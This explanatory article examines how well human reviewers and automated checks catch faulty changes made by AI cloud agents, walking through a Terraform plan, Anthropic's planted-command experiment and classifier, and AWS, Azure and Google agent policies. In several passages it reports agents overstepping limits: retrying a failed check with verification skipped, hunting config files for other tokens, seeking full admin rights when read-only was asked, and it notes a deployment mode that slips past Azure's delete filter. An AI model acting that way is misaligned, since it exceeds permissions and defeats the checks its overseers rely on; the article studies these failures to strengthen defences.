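The reviewer who catches 40% of faulty changes lets through three times as many as the one who catches 80%, but their approval rates differ by only two percentage points. Even a perfect reviewer would approve 95% of these changes, a higher rate than the original figure for Claude Code's users. Judging the reviewers requires knowing which changes were faulty and how many of those they rejected.

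The fault counts are also averages. A reviewer with an independent 80% chance of catching each fault would catch all ten in about one month in nine (0.8^10 = 0.107).

Anthropic's data on how people avoid the prompts is better evidence of habit. In the August figures, 62% of users had used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips checks. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which are written proposals for a piece of work rather than Terraform plans, compared with 3% of individual prompts. People may read a proposal more carefully than a single command, but they may also reject it because they prefer a different design, so the 39% doesn't measure how many dangerous plans they catch.

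### An experiment with planted commands

Anthropic also ran an experiment to measure directly how often people catch dangerous commands. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study and didn't tell them which behaviour the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though the dangerous command never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

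Testers refused about 17% of the planted commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop fits approval fatigue, but it could also occur because testers who click through quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner and so may make up more of the late group.

The 13.6% is a poor estimate of the share of bad Terraform plans an engineer would catch. It could be too low, because the testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own code at risk, and were probably less careful than an engineer responsible for a production account. It could also be too high, because the testers knew they were being evaluated and the planted commands were obvious, whereas a faulty infrastructure change can look much like a sound one.

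Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Anthropic used the result to justify a product decision, but the gap is very large.

Human review would have added little to the classifier here. Testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed (5%), compared with 137 of the 937 that it blocked (15%). The commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to catch too, so two successive checks can give less protection than their separate catch rates suggest.

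The classifier did somewhat worse on real mistakes. An earlier version let through 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude Code attempted in Anthropic employees' sessions (95% interval about 9% to 30%). In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

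That version saw the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the output of those commands. This makes it harder for a hostile web page or a persuasive agent to mislead the classifier, but also hides the cloud state. If a command deletes a disk by its identifier, the classifier may have no way to tell what the disk contains. In both posts, Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes infrastructure changes themselves.

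### Reading a plan

A Terraform plan gives a reviewer much more to work with than a single command. Suppose a user asks an agent to give the web server more power and make the batch machine cheaper. The agent edits the files, and Terraform produces this invented and shortened plan:

```
  # azurerm_linux_virtual_machine.web will be updated in-place
  ~ resource "azurerm_linux_virtual_machine" "web" {
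      ~ size = "Standard_D2s_v5" -> "Standard_D4s_v5"
    }

  # azurerm_linux_virtual_machine.batch must be replaced
-/+ resource "azurerm_linux_virtual_machine" "batch" {
      + eviction_policy = "Deallocate" # forces replacement
      ~ priority        = "Regular" -> "Spot" # forces replacement
    }

  # azurerm_managed_disk.reports will be destroyed
  # (because azurerm_managed_disk.reports is not in configuration)
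  - resource "azurerm_managed_disk" "reports" {
      - disk_size_gb = 512 -> null
      - name         = "reports-data" -> null
    }

Plan: 1 to add, 1 to change, 2 to destroy.
```

A reviewer might start with the last line of the plan, which lists two deletions even though the user didn't ask for any. One is for the batch machine, which is being replaced, because Terraform counts a replacement as one addition and one deletion. The other is for the reports disk.

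Terraform's plan would delete that disk because its description is no longer in the files. Perhaps the agent thought the description was a leftover and removed it. Nothing in the request justifies deleting the disk, so the reviewer should reject the plan and ask why the description disappeared.

The replacement follows from the request, since spot pricing is cheaper and Azure can't apply it to an existing VM. But the new machine won't have the files on the old machine's disk, so the reviewer still has to find out whether any of them matter. The plan lists the disk's settings but not its files.

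Resizing the web server is the least risky of the three changes, but it reboots a running VM, and the plan doesn't show the reboot. A reviewer who knows Azure would schedule it for a time when traffic is low.

The plan doesn't show whether Azure has room for the new resources, because Terraform doesn't check. The larger web server needs two more processor cores, and the spot machine draws on a separate quota. If that quota is exhausted, the attempt to create the spot machine will fail after Terraform has already destroyed the old batch machine.

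A plan can also be out of date by the time someone approves it. If Terraform produces a plan on Friday and somebody approves it on Monday, a colleague may have put new data over the weekend on a disk that the plan would delete. Terraform rejects a saved plan if the state file has changed since the plan was made, but this check misses changes made outside Terraform because they don't alter the state file.

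Undocumented dependencies are the hardest to see. For example, the finance team might have a script that attaches the reports disk to a machine on the last day of each month. Terraform doesn't manage the script, so it has no record that the script uses the disk, and the disk looks unused for most of the month. Only someone who knows about the script or asks around will catch this.

AWS's operations agent maps dependencies across code repositories and reviews a proposed code change against the live production environment. It might find the finance script if the script's code were in a connected repository. AWS describes what the review covers but doesn't say how many faulty changes it catches.

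Whether a reviewer catches a problem also depends on what they see. In one example pipeline from AWS, its agent diagnoses an incident, the coding agent Kiro edits the code, and deployment starts when a person approves the edit, which is the only human step. In a code comparison, the switch to spot pricing appears as a couple of changed lines, with nothing to mark it as a replacement. The reviewer would need to see the plan alongside the code to notice that the change will remove a machine.

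### Checks that don't rely on attention

Automatic checks don't get tired, but each one stops only certain failures.

A policy rule is a test that a program runs on the plan before anyone can apply it. A rule that rejects any plan to delete a disk without the owner's approval would stop the invented plan even if the reviewer overlooked the last block. The rule has to run somewhere the agent can't switch it off. In one case adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log, a deployment failed a preliminary check, and the agent retried it with an option that skipped verification.

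*AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) describes a stricter form of such rules. AWS Greenlight, in preview since 1 December 2026, turns a customer's guidelines into formal rules and uses mathematical logic to prove that an agent will stay within them. AWS offers it as an alternative to having agents wait constantly for people. A proof can cover situations nobody thought to test, but it can't show that the customer wrote the right rule. For example, a rule against deleting anything labelled "production" doesn't protect a production disk that nobody labelled.

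Narrow credentials limit what a mistaken agent can reach, as a staging-only token would have done at PocketOS. AWS recommends giving its own operations agent read-only permissions that cover only the services the customer uses and name specific actions. An agent that makes changes also needs write access, and one solution is to issue credentials for each change.

Takayama (2026) explains in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations* how AWS restricts an agent to the change that was approved. The customer gives the agent a role, which sets the upper limit on what it can do. When somebody approves a change, AWS issues temporary credentials that cover only the approved operation and resources. An agent with approval to add a network route can't use those credentials to change a database. But the credentials don't prevent a mistake in the approved change itself.

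Separate credentials also work only if the agent can't reach the ones it isn't meant to use. The PocketOS agent used a token from an unrelated file, and Anthropic describes an agent that responded to an authentication error by searching configuration files for other tokens. In another Anthropic case, a user asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to grant full administrative control of the account, but auto mode blocked the attempt. An agent that can grant permissions can remove its own limits, so somebody else should hold that power.

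A deletion lock, such as the deletion protection that Grigorev's database lacked, blocks deletion even if the agent has permission to delete and a hurried reviewer has approved the plan. The agent's credentials shouldn't allow it to remove the lock. A lock on the reports disk would have prevented its deletion, but the other two changes might still have gone through, because Terraform doesn't reverse completed steps when another one fails.

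Backups limit the loss from a faulty change but don't prevent it. They need to be stored where the agent's credentials don't work, ideally in a separate account, since both of the well-documented deletions in 2026 also removed the backups that the customer could see. Teams should also practise restoring them, because a backup that takes three days to restore may be of little use to a business that needs its bookings the next day.

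A trial run in a test account finds errors that appear only on deployment, such as a VM size that isn't available as a spot instance. It won't reproduce production's quotas and data, or the finance team's script. In the invented example, the trial would delete a test copy of the reports disk and report success.

Checks after a change can catch some of the problems missed beforehand. AWS's *OPS06-BP01 Plan for unsuccessful changes* recommends monitoring each deployment so that engineers can quickly decide whether to reverse it, and keeping changes small to speed up recovery. According to AWS's *Document history*, in December 2026 AWS documented how customers can run its agent's repair plans one stage at a time and stop or roll back between stages. Rolling back works well when a web server slows down after a resize, but it does not recover a deleted disk. Agents also often left cleanup unfinished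 on running machines, which a check made immediately after the change can miss.

### What the providers' own agents may do without approval

AWS, Microsoft and Google each sell an agent for operating their clouds, and their documentation describes when the agent must ask for approval. AWS Ops Agent, called AWS DevOps Agent until late 2026, and Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent investigate incidents and can make repairs. Google's Gemini Cloud Assist answers requests in a chat panel and also investigates problems in the background. A dash means the documentation describes no such category.

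| Agent | Acts without approval | Acts after approval | Refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Ops Agent | Reads | Changes on AWS's list of supported actions | Deletions and some permission changes |
| Azure SRE Agent, Review mode | Reads, emails, chat messages | Changes to Azure resources | Deletions, commands for stored secrets |
| Azure SRE Agent, Autonomous mode | The same, plus changes its permissions allow | Changes beyond its permissions | Deletions, commands for stored secrets |
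| Gemini Cloud Assist, in chat | Reads | Any change to a resource | – |
| Gemini Cloud Assist, in the background | Reads of logs and monitoring data | – | – |

AWS is the most restrictive about changes. Its agent gained the ability to make them on 25 August 2026, and this ability is off by default, according to AWS's *What's new*. AWS says that after a customer turns it on, the agent proposes the exact operation, the target and the steps for undoing it, and runs nothing until somebody approves.

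Takayama tested this on a demonstration application. In one scenario, the application couldn't reach its database because a firewall rule was missing. The agent worked out the repair but couldn't make it, because adding a firewall rule wasn't on AWS's list of supported actions. In another, a network route was missing. Takayama approved the repair, the agent added the route and the application recovered.

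The agent won't delete instances, storage buckets, tables or similar resources, even with approval. According to the AWS guide that Takayama quotes, people should delete such resources themselves, with their own credentials. This restriction would presumably also prevent the agent from replacing a VM by deleting it and creating another.

Microsoft's default settings don't always require human approval before its agent makes a change. In October 2025, Microsoft said that, by default, the agent never changed Azure resources without explicit human approval. New agents still start in Review mode, which requires approval, but according to Microsoft's *Run Modes*, incident response plans and scheduled tasks now default to Autonomous mode. The same page recommends Review mode for production incidents, so customers must change the default on their production response plans to follow that recommendation.

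Permissions provide some protection. Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations* says that the agent has read-only access until the customer grants it more. If the agent lacks permission for a change, it requests temporary access, even in Autonomous mode. It also doesn't change resources that are locked as read-only. The risk is greatest for customers who grant broad permissions and keep the default mode.

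Microsoft's agent blocks commands that contain a delete or remove operation and directs the user to the web console. Such a filter may miss some deletions. Azure has a deployment mode that deletes any resource in a resource group that isn't in the new template, and the command for it contains neither "delete" nor "remove". Microsoft's description of the filter doesn't mention this mode.

In Google's chat panel, the agent has the same permissions as the person using it, and Google Cloud requires explicit consent for every change. The background agent has its own identity and can read only logs and monitoring data unless an administrator grants it more permissions. Google doesn't say whether this agent would ask for consent before making changes if an administrator allowed it to make them.

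### Which changes need a person

The invented company could have someone review all 200 monthly changes, or only deletions, replacements and changes to shared resources. Suppose these three kinds make up 40 of the 200 changes and contain 6 of the 10 faults. The table shows the average number of faults that get through.

| Changes reviewed | Share of faults caught in review | Faults among the 40 | Other faults | Total |
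|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 80% | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| All 200 | 40% | 3.6 | 2.4 | 6.0 |
| Only the 40 | 80% | 1.2 | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| Only the 40 | 40% | 3.6 | 4.0 | 7.6 |

If reviewers catch 80% of faults whatever their workload, reviewing every change is safer but takes five times as long. At ten minutes a change, the company would spend about 33 hours a month on review instead of 7.

Selective review makes more sense if the workload tires reviewers. Suppose they catch 40% of faults when they review every change, and 80% when they review only the 40 riskier ones. The total number of missed faults hardly changes, from 6.0 to 5.2, but the number missed among the riskier changes falls from 3.6 to 1.2. The four faults in unreviewed changes affect new resources and updates to unshared ones, where mistakes are usually easier to reverse. Selective review reduces the total only if reviewers catch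 at least 67% of the faults in the smaller group.

A lighter workload may not improve reviewers' attention much. Anthropic's testers did worse later in their sessions, which suggests that fewer prompts would help, but even early on they refused only about 17% of the dangerous commands. A company would probably also need to change what reviewers see, for example by putting the user's request next to the plan and listing deletions first.

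The agent shouldn't decide which changes to send for review. In the experiments with vague instructions, agents were about as likely to act when the blast radius was large as when it was small. A program can find deletions and replacements in a Terraform plan, which labels both. Shared resources are harder to find because somebody has to keep a list of them or label them in the cloud account.

Some updates to unshared resources deserve review too. Opening a firewall to the internet or granting somebody administrative access deletes nothing, but either could lead to a serious breach. Microsoft gives the command for granting access as an example of a change its agent can make. A sensible review list would therefore include changes to permissions and network access. It could also include any plan with far more changes than the request implies, a rule that would have flagged the plan that duplicated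 Grigorev's resources.

Microsoft suggests another way to shorten the list, in which customers watch the agent's proposals in Review mode for two to four weeks, then switch the kinds they consistently approve to Autonomous mode. Consistent approval is a reasonable basis for automating the restart of a test server, but it is weak evidence for automating anything riskier. If an engineer checks 20 proposals of one kind and finds no faults, the true fault rate could still be as high as 14% (the 95% upper limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/20)), even if the engineer would have noticed every fault. The 20 approvals are weaker evidence still if the engineer was approving out of habit.

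A company can measure its own reviewers' catch rate by copying Anthropic's method. It could plant faulty plans in the review queue, make sure the system never applies them, and count how many the reviewers reject. If they rejected 40 out of 50, the 95% confidence interval would be about 67% to 89%, which is narrow enough to distinguish a catch rate of 80% from one of 40%.
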